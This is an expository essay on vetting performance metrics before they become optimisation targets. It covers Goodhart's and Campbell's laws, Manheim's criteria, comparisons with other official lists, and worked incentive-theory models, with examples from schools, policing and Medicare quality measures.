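# Criteria for vetting performance metrics before they are used as optimisation targets

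## Why measures fail as targets, and the criteria used to vet them

A performance metric is a number that people use to judge how well something is working, such as a school, a hospital, a salesperson or a computer program. People often attach a reward to the number, such as funding or a bonus, and machine learning developers similarly train models to raise a score. The number then becomes an optimisation target, and it may stop describing performance as well as it did before. Vetting a metric means examining it before it becomes a target, to predict whether this will happen and how much damage it would do. Economists, statisticians, civil servants and AI researchers have all written on the problem, mostly without much reference to each other. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) combines much of this work into seven criteria and a process for designing metrics.

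### The terms, in one classroom

In one of Manheim's examples, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more. The teacher's *goal* is for the students to learn. A goal is what the designer of a metric wants to bring about. The number of questions each student asks is a *measure*, a number that describes some part of a system. If the teacher starts using this count to decide which students need help, it becomes a *metric*, a measure that somebody uses to make decisions or give rewards. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for learning, which the teacher cannot measure directly.

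Then the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. This makes the count a *target*, a metric that earns people or machines a reward when they raise it, lower it or keep it within a limit. Students break no rule by asking more questions, but some of the questions are pointless and use up time in which the class might have learned something. *Gaming* means raising the metric in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. *Validity* is the degree to which a metric reflects the goal it stands for. The count of questions was more valid the day before the announcement than a month after it.

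### What Goodhart and Campbell observed

Two people described this kind of failure in the mid-1970s, and they were not describing quite the same thing.

Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England, where Charles Goodhart worked, estimated how much money the public would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, and in 1971 it gave up its direct limits on bank lending. Banks then competed hard for deposits. The money supply, broadly defined, grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated. In a recollection reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened such relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns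 seemed worst in the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he turned this observation into a law, intended as a throwaway joke, that a regularity statisticians have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, reached the idea through evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, and Manheim thinks he probably found the idea first. Campbell claimed that the more heavily a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was police forces judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes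 solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the police figures. The sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell relied on believed that many of these confessions were false. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

Campbell also claimed that using a measure to make decisions can corrupt the process it is meant to monitor, which Goodhart's claim does not cover. In the burglary case, the clearance rate became less accurate, as Goodhart had in mind, but the courts also began to deliver worse justice. Someone who vets a metric only for whether it will stay accurate can miss this second kind of harm.

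The best-known wording came twenty years later. Manheim traces one version to Keith Hoskin, who wrote in 1996 that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In a 1997 article on audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the form now usually quoted as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions are easier to remember than Goodhart's original, but they also make a much stronger claim, since he described only a tendency. If every target became a bad measure, vetting would be pointless because no metric could pass. Campbell, however, named the census and the cost-of-living index as indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion, and wanted researchers to find out what protected them. A more defensible reading of Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less informative once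 it becomes a target, and that the size of the loss depends on the metric, the reward and the people who respond to the reward.

### Four ways the link can break

Neither law explains the failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that had all been called Goodhart's law. In the paper, a "regulator" is whoever acts on the metric. The regulator cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a metric *M*. In the basic case, the regulator accepts every option on which *M* reaches some threshold *c* and rejects the rest. This rule can fail to serve *G* as *c* rises, or as people begin to act on *M* instead of only reading it.

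**Selecting on noise.** If *M* equals *G* plus random error, options with a very high *M* tend to have both a high *G* and a lucky error. Their *G* therefore tends to be lower than their *M*, and the gap grows as the metric gets noisier. Manheim illustrates this with basketball, where height and skill go together, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest few. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect "regressional" and point out that it affects every inexact metric. It is the mildest of the four effects because, in this simple model, selecting on *M* still yields better options than not selecting at all.

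A measure can fail as a target when the system moves outside the range in which the measure was observed to correlate with the goal. This is called "extremal" failure. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately up to the speed it was designed for and too low beyond that. Anyone who learned the relation between its readings and storm damage on ordinary days will then underestimate the damage from a hurricane. The same failure can occur with a perfect instrument, either because the observer fitted too simple a rule to the ordinary cases or because the system behaves differently at the extremes.

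**A measure can fail as a target when its link to the goal is not causal.** Students who attend class may learn more than those who don't. If the reason is that keen students both attend and study, forcing everyone to attend will raise attendance without improving learning. Manheim pictures the newly present students asleep at their desks or disrupting the lesson for others. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith and the data are accurate, because compulsory attendance removes the link between attendance and keenness that made attendance informative.

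**Adaptation by other people.** When a regulator rewards a metric, people with their own goals may find a way to raise it that the regulator had not considered, and the result can be worse than if there had been no reward. For example, colonial authorities in India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant tell this story but note that it may not have happened. People who game a metric can exploit noise and extremes, or tamper with causes, so "adversarial" failures often contain one of the other mechanisms.

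The distinction is useful to someone vetting a metric because the remedies differ. A larger sample reduces noise but doesn't stop people from gaming the metric, as the cobra breeders did, and a rule against cheating doesn't help when changing the metric has no effect on the goal, as with the wind gauge. To catch a non-causal link, the designer needs to know why the metric and the goal move together, and even plentiful past data may not show this. The taxonomy is limited because Manheim and Garrabrant built it from deliberately simple models with a single metric. They don't estimate how common each failure is, and they note that the four often occur together.

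The taxonomy leaves out a further failure because it assumes that the regulator knows what *G* is, an assumption Manheim drops in a later paper. A committee whose members want different things from a school may choose a metric as a compromise without agreeing on what the school is for, and there may then be no number that correlates with everything they want.

### Manheim's seven criteria

Manheim offers the criteria as properties that are often important and expects particular fields to add others. The questions below are condensed from the paper.

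| Criterion | Questions about the candidate metric |
|---|---|
| Cost | Do the data already exist free of charge? If not, how much will it cost to collect them? |
| Availability | Does someone already hold the data, or must someone gather them? Do they arrive with a lag? |
| Immediacy | Will feedback reach people fast enough? Will delays make the system unstable or leave people uncertain? |
| Simplicity | Do participants understand the metric, its inputs and the effect of their own behaviour on it, well enough for the reward to influence them? Do they understand it well enough to manipulate it? |
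| Fairness | Is the metric commensurate with the actual goals? Do some groups benefit disproportionately? Does the behaviour it encourages leave other people or departments worse off? |
| Trust | Do the people who run the metric and the people it measures each believe that the other side won't manipulate it? If someone does, will both sides be able to tell? |
| Non-corruptibility | Who is able to change the data? Does the reward give participants a reason to cheat, and the system a means? Can administrators manipulate the result? |

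Some of the criteria are similar. Availability and immediacy both involve delay, and Manheim's running text treats them as a single item, for a total of six. Availability concerns whether the designer can get the data, while immediacy concerns whether the people under the incentive get feedback in time to change what they do. For example, an end-of-year bonus based on figures the company has had since March uses available data but gives late feedback.

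Trust is also similar to non-corruptibility, but it concerns whether people believe someone can alter the number, rather than whether someone actually can. Manheim thinks the perception of manipulation alone can do enough harm to outweigh any benefit from the metric. For both criteria, the questions cover administrators as well as participants, whereas most accounts of gaming describe only manipulation by the people being measured.

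Simplicity is the only criterion whose questions conflict with each other. A metric that participants understand well will motivate them, but they will also see how to game it. Conflicts also arise between criteria throughout the list, and Manheim charts how thirteen design strategies, including secrecy and randomisation, help on some criteria and hurt on others.

### How other lists compare

Manheim was not the first to draw up such a list. The British government produced one in March 2001, in HM Treasury's *Choosing the right FABRIC* (2001), which, as Hansard (2001) records, the Treasury published jointly with four other public bodies, including the national statistics office and the government's auditors. It contains eight criteria for a single measure: relevant, free of perverse incentives, attributable, well-defined, timely, reliable, comparable and verifiable. Six more apply to an organisation's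 whole set of measures and supply the acronym: focused, appropriate, balanced, robust, integrated and cost-effective. The guidance has lasted. The National Audit Office, in *Performance measurement* (2016), was still recommending the six as a prompt fifteen years later. (It uses "target" more narrowly than the classroom example does, for a specific level of performance that an organisation aims to reach.)

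Statisticians were less happy with how the government was using its indicators. *Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005), the report of a Royal Statistical Society working party, set out fourteen requirements. Several overlap with the Treasury's, including relevance to the objective, timeliness and the avoidance of perverse behaviour. Others are more statistical, such as adequate precision, adequate coverage of the population, and enough statistical power to show a change within the monitoring period.

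The other two lists come from narrower fields. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), by Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, covers self-driving cars. It requires measurement methods to be valid, feasible, reliable and non-manipulatable, according to Occupational Health & Safety's article *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018). *Frequently Used Criteria for Selecting Performance Measures*, drawn from the work of Dudley and Rosenthal, lists eight criteria for American health care. They include whether the condition being measured is common or severe, whether providers differ on the measure, whether providers can see how it is calculated, and whether patients would use the result to choose a provider.

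In some form, all of these lists include cost, and all but the health-care list include resistance to manipulation. That omission is odd, because if patients use a number to choose their doctors, doctors have a reason to improve it by any means they can. The overlap among the remaining lists is mildly reassuring, since the people who wrote them had different jobs and different failures in view. It would count for more if they had worked independently, but Bird and colleagues cite the Treasury guidance and Manheim cites the RAND report. Neither Manheim nor Bird and colleagues report any test of whether metrics that meet their criteria later fail less often. In 2005, Bird and colleagues asked for research into how to evaluate new monitoring schemes, which suggests they thought the question was still open.

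Two differences between the lists matter more than their overlap. The first is that Manheim's seven criteria omit statistical reliability, which the Treasury, the Royal Statistical Society and RAND all require in some form. Bird and colleagues show why it matters with a national target that at least 75% of pupils should reach a literacy standard. With a single class of thirty, a teacher can be 99% confident of meeting the same target only if the expected pass rate is close to 90%, because chance has a large effect on the results of so few pupils. A metric could be cheap, quick, simple and impossible to fake, and still reward teachers largely for luck. This is another case of selection on noise, and vetting that followed Manheim's list to the letter could miss it.

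The other difference concerns validity. RAND lists it as a criterion and defines it for vehicles as a measure's ability to determine what is safe and what is unsafe. The Treasury's criterion "relevant" is similar, as is the first of Bird and colleagues' requirements, that an indicator be directly relevant to the main objective or "an obviously adequate proxy measure". In the health-care list, the word "valid" applies only to the source of the data. Manheim places validity mainly in the design process that surrounds the criteria. The designer should understand the system's causal structure and identify the goals before listing the desirable properties of a metric, and then ask how each possible measure relates to the outcomes. Of the seven criteria, only fairness touches on validity, through its question about being commensurate with the goals.

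Manheim's arrangement seems better for a metric that will carry rewards. When validity is only one of eight or fourteen criteria, people may accept slightly less of it in return for a large saving in cost. But the other criteria matter only if the metric tracks the goal. Choosing a basketball team by height would be free, immediate, simple and very hard to cheat. It would do well on most of Manheim's seven criteria and still pick the wrong players. According to the Treasury guidance, an imperfect measure of something important is often better than none. That is probably right for planning and setting priorities, but it is much less safe once pay depends on the number. Manheim argues that introducing a mediocre measurement system too early is often far worse than having none.

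### The order of a vetting

It makes sense, then, to begin with the goal and its link to the metric. The designer writes down the goal, explains why raising the metric should achieve it, and checks that explanation against any existing data, including data on how noisy the metric is at the level where rewards will be given. A metric that fails these checks can be dropped before anyone spends money estimating the cost of collecting it.

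Designers check each surviving candidate against the criteria one at a time. This helps prevent them from choosing a metric because the data are already available and finding other justifications afterwards. Manheim does not object to choosing a convenient metric when little is at stake, provided the designer does so deliberately and is aware of the possible problems.

The designer can see conflicts between the criteria only after assessing the metric against each one. A version of the metric that is harder to game may be slower or more expensive, or participants may think it unfair, so somebody has to decide which drawback to accept.

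The last step is to try the metric out. Data collected before the reward is introduced can show a good deal about noise and something about range, but very little about how people will behave once their pay or grade depends on the number, which is what went wrong in the classroom. Manheim's outline of the process has no pilot stage and ends with a date for reviewing the metric. Bird and colleagues want pilot studies before full introduction, with time in the schedule for revisions, and a written protocol that records the perverse behaviour practitioners warned of and what the designers did about it. How much of this is worth doing depends on the stakes. Manheim says the time spent on design should be proportional to the metric's importance, its potential effects and the likelihood that someone will manipulate it.

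## Stating the goal and testing whether the metric tracks it

Manheim starts the design process by asking what the metric is for, whom it will affect, who will use it and whose goals count. Even answers that seem obvious can turn out to differ when two people write them down separately.

### Whether there is one goal

Manheim's list of what people want from education includes academic contribution, satisfaction with life, fitness for the job market, curiosity and informed citizens. All are hard to measure, some conflict, and the people who set priorities rarely discuss them. An average grade can be a valid metric only for one item on the list or a specified mixture of items, not for "education" in general.

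The h-index has the same problem. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed it in 2005 to characterise a researcher's scientific output. It is the largest number *h* for which *h* of the researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. Hirsch recommended it partly because anyone could calculate it from an existing database, and universities and funders now use it in decisions about tenure and grants. Manheim objects that "scientific output" is so underspecified that it is nearly incoherent as a goal.

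A researcher with three papers, each cited a thousand times, has an h-index of 3, while a researcher with ten papers, each cited ten times, has an h-index of 10. A committee that wants rare, influential discoveries would probably prefer the first, and a department that needs a steady flow of competent work might prefer the second. More data can't settle which ranking is right, because that depends on what the evaluator wants. Manheim adds that datasets and software receive fewer citations than their importance deserves, and that pressure to publish in leading journals gives researchers a reason to keep a dataset private for their own later papers. Manheim doesn't estimate how much the index has changed what scientists do.

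A metric needs a goal of its own, but that goal can be much narrower than the agency's mission. Robert Behn, in *Why Measure Performance?* (2003), a study of public management, pointed out that managers who wait for Congress or a city council to agree on a coherent mission will never measure anything. He therefore tolerates vague goals, but vagueness does more harm once pay depends on the metric. Manheim suggests structured discussion to find a goal everyone can accept, even if it is nobody's favourite. Where that fails, Manheim thinks a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing.

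The choice of metric can also depend on whose goals count. Behn gives the example of a state agency that licenses drivers and inspects cars. Its mission is road safety, but most citizens care about how long they stand in line. Waiting time is a sensible metric if the agency wants to win public support. But if the agency paid examiners for short queues, they could rush driving tests, putting other road users at risk.

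### What people will use the metric for

Behn identified eight purposes for which public managers measure performance, and argued that no single measure suits all of them.

| Purpose | The manager's question | Kind of measure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | How well is the agency doing? | Outcomes, set against inputs and outside influences |
| Control | Are staff doing what they should? | Inputs and behaviour that managers can regulate |
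| Budget | Where should the money go? | Outcomes or outputs per unit of cost |
| Motivate | How can managers get people to do what improvement requires? | Outputs, reported almost immediately, against production targets |
| Promote | How can the agency convince outsiders that it does a good job? | Easily understood results that citizens care about |
| Celebrate | Which achievements deserve a celebration? | Periodic targets that give people a real sense of accomplishment |
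| Learn | Why is something working or failing? | Detailed, disaggregated data that can reveal surprises |
| Improve | Who should do what differently? | Links between changes inside the agency and its results |

Evaluation and motivation need different metrics. To judge a school system, a manager would want to know whether its pupils became productive workers and responsible citizens. That outcome can't be used to motivate teachers, because it is known only decades later and depends on much besides their teaching, so societies use test scores as a short-term proxy. Budgeting needs different information from either. If a fire department misses its targets, the city can't tell from the figures alone whether to cut the department's budget, raise it or replace the chief.

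To evaluate an agency, Behn wants managers to ask what would have happened without it, and a raw average can be badly misleading here. Suppose School A has 90 pupils from rich families, of whom 80% pass an exam, and 10 from poor families, of whom 40% pass. School B has 10 rich pupils and 90 poor ones, with pass rates of 90% and 50%. School B does better with both groups, but its overall pass rate is 54% against School A's 76%, so the overall rate ranks the schools in the wrong order if the goal is good teaching.

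A measure can also start with one purpose and acquire another. Researchers developed and validated the UK's Year 1 phonics check, a reading test for children aged five and six, to identify those at risk of struggling with reading. According to Manheim, it quickly became part of an "accountability agenda" that used the results to grade teachers and schools. The original validation couldn't show that a school with rising scores is teaching reading better, especially once the school has a reason to drill its pupils for the test. Manheim gives no figures on what happened to the scores, so the case doesn't show how much the new use reduced the test's validity.

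In the United States, insurers have similarly distorted mental health diagnosis by using it to decide which treatments to pay for. If an insurer covers medication for panic disorder but not for generalised anxiety disorder, a clinician whose patient can't otherwise afford treatment has a strong reason to record panic disorder. Doing so makes the record less accurate, even if the clinician is acting entirely for the patient's good.

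A measure meant only for diagnosis may be gamed even if its designers promise to attach no reward to it. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) notes that teachers may teach to the test even when they aren't paid for scores, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a raise or a better class later. Behn likewise expects people to use almost any measure for evaluation, whatever its designers intended. It therefore seems wise to vet a measure for the harshest use it is likely to get. A designer who wants only diagnosis could collect the data from a sample too small to rank individual teachers.

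### Why a past correlation is weak evidence

Once the goal is clear, designers usually look for a metric that has correlated with it in the past. Some arithmetic shows that such a correlation proves little, even if nobody games the metric.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 job applicants. Let *V* be an applicant's true value to the firm, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The firm can't see *V*, but it has a test score *M* = *V* + noise. *V* and the noise are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. The variance of *M* is then 2, and its correlation with *V* is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which many recruiters would welcome in a hiring test.

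The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a firm that could see *V* would hire someone whose *V* is about 3.2. A firm that hires the top scorer gets someone whose *M* is about 3.2 × √2, or 4.6. Value and noise contribute equally to the variance of *M*, so on average half of that score is value and half is luck. The new employee's *V* is therefore about 2.3, which is 0.9 lower than if the firm had been able to select on *V* directly.

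The correlation is also weaker among the people the firm cares about most. In this model it is 0.71 across all applicants, 0.38 among the top tenth by score and 0.30 among the top hundredth. If a bonus goes to the top hundredth, the relevant figure is 0.30, which a validation study on the whole population won't measure.

The normal distribution is a favourable assumption because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Noise has heavy tails when such errors are much more common. As a crude example, suppose the test is exactly right for 99% of applicants, but a clerical error adds 10 points to the scores of 0.5% and subtracts 10 from another 0.5%. The variance of the noise is still 1, so the correlation is still 0.71. About five of the 1,000 applicants now have 10 extra points, and the top scorer is almost always one of them. The *V* of the person hired averages about 1.1, less than half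 the average with the noisier-looking test.

If the noise follows a power law, the largest errors outgrow the largest values as the pool of applicants grows, and the expected *V* of the winner falls back towards the average of the whole pool. This matters for anyone who selects very hard on a score, including developers who train an AI model against a reward model. A correlation coefficient can't distinguish the two kinds of noise. A better check is to take the twenty highest-scoring cases in the existing data and assess each against the goal by a slower, more careful method.

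Correlations don't chain together reliably either. A sports team might use 100-metre times as a metric of athleticism, and athleticism as a guide to success in the sport. If both correlations are 0.7, the correlation between sprint times and success could be anything from slightly below zero to 1. Manheim illustrates this with basketball, where height and coordination both help a player, but very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones.

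Finally, the link may not be causal, as with class attendance. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price both rise in a boom and fall in a recession. But Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a review of the economics of incentives, notes that earnings reflect only short-run actions, whereas the share price also reflects long-run ones. A manager whose bonus depends on earnings will neglect the long run, however high the correlation. Gibbons cites an early version of *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) for the lesson that a metric is valuable if rewarding it induces valuable actions, which a high correlation with the goal does not guarantee.

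### How effort moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of why rewards can induce the wrong actions. In earlier economic models, the worker had a single task, so a stronger incentive meant more work. In this model, the worker has several tasks, some of them hard to measure, so a reward also affects how the worker divides attention between them.

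They use the dispute over paying teachers for test scores. Suppose that tests capture basic skills but not higher-order thinking, and that teachers will teach some of the latter without a bonus, because they care about it. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best reward per unit of basic skills is

reward = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. *C*₁₂ is how much extra effort on basic skills raises the cost, to the teacher, of further effort on thinking skills. *C*₂₂ is how much extra effort on thinking skills raises that same cost. If the two kinds of teaching don't interfere with each other, *C*₁₂ is zero and the reward should equal the full value of basic skills. If *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half and both kinds of effort are worth 1, the best reward falls to 0.5. If effort on thinking skills is worth 2 instead,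 the best reward is zero, and the school should pay nothing for test scores even though they measure something it wants. Above 2, the formula gives a negative reward.

The formula can also support test-based pay. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, *C*₁₂ is negative, and the reward should be higher than the value of basic skills alone. The argument about teachers' bonuses is therefore partly an empirical question of whether time spent on the tested material helps other teaching or displaces it. A designer can ask teachers about this before adopting a bonus.

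Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, about a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of the latter. The builder has a single supply of attention to divide between tasks, finds it equally burdensome to spend on any of them, and will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee. Under these assumptions, any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the builder to move all attention to speed. The value of the job then drops to zero, so the best contract is a flat fee. The result is this extreme because attention in the model is perfectly interchangeable between tasks. Real builders probably can't or won't abandon care altogether for a tiny bonus, but the model seems right that a bonus would shift their attention toward speed.

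The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits their theory but is a weak test of it, because other explanations could account for the same patterns. In a study of electronics firms, Anderson and Schmittlein found that the best predictor of a firm employing its own sales staff, rather than using independent representatives, was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this if sales staff also build up customer goodwill, which nobody can measure. In fast food, franchisees paid the parent company at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees also gain or lose with the restaurant's long-term value, so strong rewards for current sales are less likely to make them run it down.

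The theory suggests several remedies besides a weaker reward. An employer can divide the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. In a theoretical paper on hiring managers, Chaigneau (2026) argues that firms do best to choose managers who personally care about whatever is poorly measured, and can then safely pay large bonuses on the rest. Chaigneau suggests this is one reason why companies that profess environmental and social goals often hire chief executives who share them, yet tie little of the executives' pay to those goals. Employers can also add metrics for the neglected tasks, though IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a review for policymakers, warns that extra metrics can make a scheme too complicated for employees to understand.

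### How much a distorted metric costs

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a partial metric can do damage, and Baker's analysis lets us say how much. Baker describes a metric by two properties, distortion and risk. Distortion is the mismatch between actions that raise the metric and actions that serve the goal. Gibbons (2009) sets out a simple version of this analysis in *Inside Organizations*, based on Feltham and Xie's 1994 model.

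A worker chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The employer's goal is worth *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the metric, apart from noise, is *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. Effort costs the worker ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂², so each further unit of effort on a task is harder than the last. The worker receives a salary plus a bonus of *b* for each point on the metric.

1. A worker who doesn't mind risk sets *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂. The bonus rate changes how hard the worker tries, but only the metric's weights determine how the effort divides between the tasks.
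2. The surplus is the value produced minus the cost of the effort. It comes to *b*(*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) − ½*b*²(*g*₁² + *g*₂²).
3. The bonus rate that makes this as large as possible is *b* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²).
4. Putting that rate back into the surplus gives ½(*f*₁² + *f*₂²) × cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows (*f*₁, *f*₂) and (*g*₁, *g*₂) on a graph.

Ideal effort would produce a surplus of ½(*f*₁² + *f*₂²), so using the metric yields a share of that equal to cos²θ. This share is 75% when θ is 30 degrees, 50% at 45 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

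Suppose the two tasks have values of 3 and 4. The ideal is to put 3 units of effort into the first and 4 into the second, for a surplus of 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. If the metric counts only the first task, its weights are (1, 0). The best bonus rate is then 3, and the worker puts 3 units into the first task and none into the second. The surplus is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, or 36% of what was attainable. This share equals the square of the cosine between the task values and the metric's weights, which is 3/5.

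| Metric weights | Best bonus rate | Effort on each task | Surplus | Share of attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 3 and 4 | 12.5 | 100% |
| (1, 1) | 3.5 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 12.25 | 98% |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0 and 4 | 8 | 64% |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 and 0 | 4.5 | 36% |

In the second row, the metric that adds up the two tasks has the wrong weights but loses only 2% of the surplus. Covering every important task roughly is far better here than measuring one of them perfectly. But covering more tasks can also create a way to game the metric. If a third activity has no value but raises the (1, 1) metric as much as either real task does, the worker will spend effort on it too, and the best attainable surplus falls from 12.25 to about 8.2.

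The size of the bonus also matters. With the (1, 0) metric, raising the rate from 3 to 6 eliminates the surplus, and at any higher rate the employer and worker together would be better off with no bonus. In the model, the best bonus for a distorted metric is smaller than for a well-aligned metric on the same scale, although an employer disappointed by the distorted metric may be tempted to increase it.

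Baker's second property, risk, matters when workers dislike uncertain pay. Kaarbøe and Olsen's formula for the best bonus includes a risk term, which is the worker's dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of the metric. If this term is 25 for the perfectly aligned metric (3, 4), equal to the sum of its squared weights, the best bonus halves and the surplus halves to 6.25. That is still more than the 4.5 from the noiseless metric that counts only the first task. The risk term would have to exceed about 44 before the noiseless metric became better. A designer therefore shouldn't reject a noisy metric in favour of a precise one without checking what the precise one leaves out.

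These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the most important one makes distorted metrics look better. In this model, extra effort on one task doesn't make the other any harder, and workers do nothing without a bonus, so the (1, 0) metric fails to encourage the second task but doesn't reduce effort on it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it would reduce that effort, and the loss could be larger.

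The cost of each task also matters. If the second task were four times as costly per unit, the ideal surplus would be only 6.5, and the same (1, 0) metric would secure 69% of it. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, finds that the best metric is tilted towards the tasks the worker finds easy, rather than perfectly aligned with the goal. Kaarbøe and Olsen show that a distorted metric can do better than an aligned one when workers are also building a reputation on something else, such as visible quality. The whole set of incentives a person faces, including the informal ones, has to match the goal.

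In practice nobody knows the weights to one decimal place, so the model is more useful for organising rough estimates, which is the purpose of the first test.

### Three tests of the link

The designer lists the actions people could take to raise the metric once they are rewarded for it, and traces how each would affect the goal. The designer also lists the actions that serve the goal and traces how each would affect the metric. People can game the metric through actions that raise it without serving the goal, and they are likely to neglect useful actions that don't raise it. A programmer rewarded by lines of code could pad or copy code, and would be likely to neglect deleting code that nobody needs, because that lowers the score. Rough guesses at the size of each action's effects on the metric and the goal give the two sets of weights in Baker's model.

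Choosing a metric with fewer steps between it and the thing it represents can help. Nutrition researchers often rely on what people say they eat, which is inaccurate and easy to falsify. Manheim suggests measuring actual food intake, or the micronutrients in people's bodies, because this removes some of those steps. The direction of cause and effect also matters. Important work attracts citations, but being cited more does little to make work important, so a scheme that promotes citations will have an unclear effect on science.

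**One way to test a metric is to find something that has already moved it and check whether the goal moved too.** This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows what happens when someone tries to raise the metric. Gibbons describes cases where the goal moved and cases where it didn't. When a firm that installs car windscreens switched from salaries to pay per windscreen, its output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted faster workers. The job was narrow and easy to monitor, so the metric was very close to the goal. Heinz, the food company, paid division managers bonuses only if earnings grew from the previous year. Earnings grew consistently, but only because managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services they hadn't yet received, at some cost to the company. At Sears, a commission on repair profits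 led mechanics to talk customers into repairs they didn't need.

Whether a metric will track the goal under a reward depends partly on how people raise the metric. If extra tutoring raised both test scores and later reading ability, scores can reflect learning. But a bonus for scores might not raise reading ability, because teachers could respond with practice tests instead of tutoring. The most relevant evidence comes from past rewards for the same or a similar metric, with a comparison group and a separate measure of the goal. If no such evidence exists, as is often the case, the designer should record the link between the metric and the goal as unproven and plan a trial.

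**Experts can rate a metric's validity.** Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, adjusts doctors' pay according to their scores on a set of quality measures. A committee of the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, rated the validity of the 86 measures for 2017 that were relevant to general internal medicine outside hospitals. MacLean, Kerr and Qaseem published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2018.

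Healthcare Innovation's *ACP Study* (2018) describes the committee's method as a modified version of one that RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed for weighing the benefits and harms of medical treatments. The American College of Physicians' *Performance Measure Review* lists the five domains in which the committee scores each measure on a nine-point scale:

- importance, including whether there is room for improvement and whether the measure leads to better clinical outcomes;
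- appropriate care, meaning that the benefits of the care outweigh its harms;
- the quality, quantity and consistency of the clinical evidence;
- specifications, including whether the measure is precise and can tell good care from poor;
- feasibility and applicability, including whether doctors can influence the result.

The American College of Physicians' *ACP calls for a 'time out' to assess and revise approach* (2018) reports that the committee rated 32 of the 86 measures (37%) as valid, 30 (35%) as not valid and 24 (28%) as uncertain. The committee judged the evidence insufficient for 19 of the 30 invalid measures. One of these required doctors to screen every patient aged 65 or over for maltreatment and to document a follow-up plan. Elder abuse is a serious problem, but the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that reviews the evidence for preventive care, had not found enough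 evidence to justify routine screening. The second test applies here because a doctor could score 100% on this measure without anyone knowing whether patients were safer as a result.

Poorly specified exclusions were another common fault. A treatment may help most patients with a condition but not those who are frail or already dying. If the measure counts everyone, a doctor who correctly withholds the treatment from these patients gets a lower score. An average correlation would hide the fact that the treatment helps only some of the patients counted.

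Earlier vetting by other bodies seems to have helped, though not enough. The committee rated as valid 59% of the measures developed by the National Committee for Quality Assurance and 48% of those endorsed by the National Quality Forum, two organisations that specialise in quality measurement, compared with 27% of measures without such backing. It rated 7%, 22% and 49% as invalid, respectively. The pattern is consistent with careful review filtering out some bad measures, although the two organisations may simply have attracted better candidates. About half of the measures endorsed by the National Quality Forum still did not receive a valid rating from the committee.

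The headline figure of 37% warrants caution because the raters belonged to the profession whose pay depended on the measures, and the College undertook the review in response to doctors' complaints. The ratings are also judgements, and neither the College nor Healthcare Innovation reports a check on whether patients fared better where doctors did well on the measures rated valid. Still, 19 of the rejections rested on a lack of evidence, which outsiders can verify. A designer who borrows the method could reduce the conflict of interest by including raters whom the metric will not affect, and by having everyone score alone before the group discussion. MacLean, Kerr and Qaseem suggested that a more rigorous method could catch flawed measures before launch, but in this case Medicare had already tied payments to all 86 measures.

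## Cost, availability and immediacy

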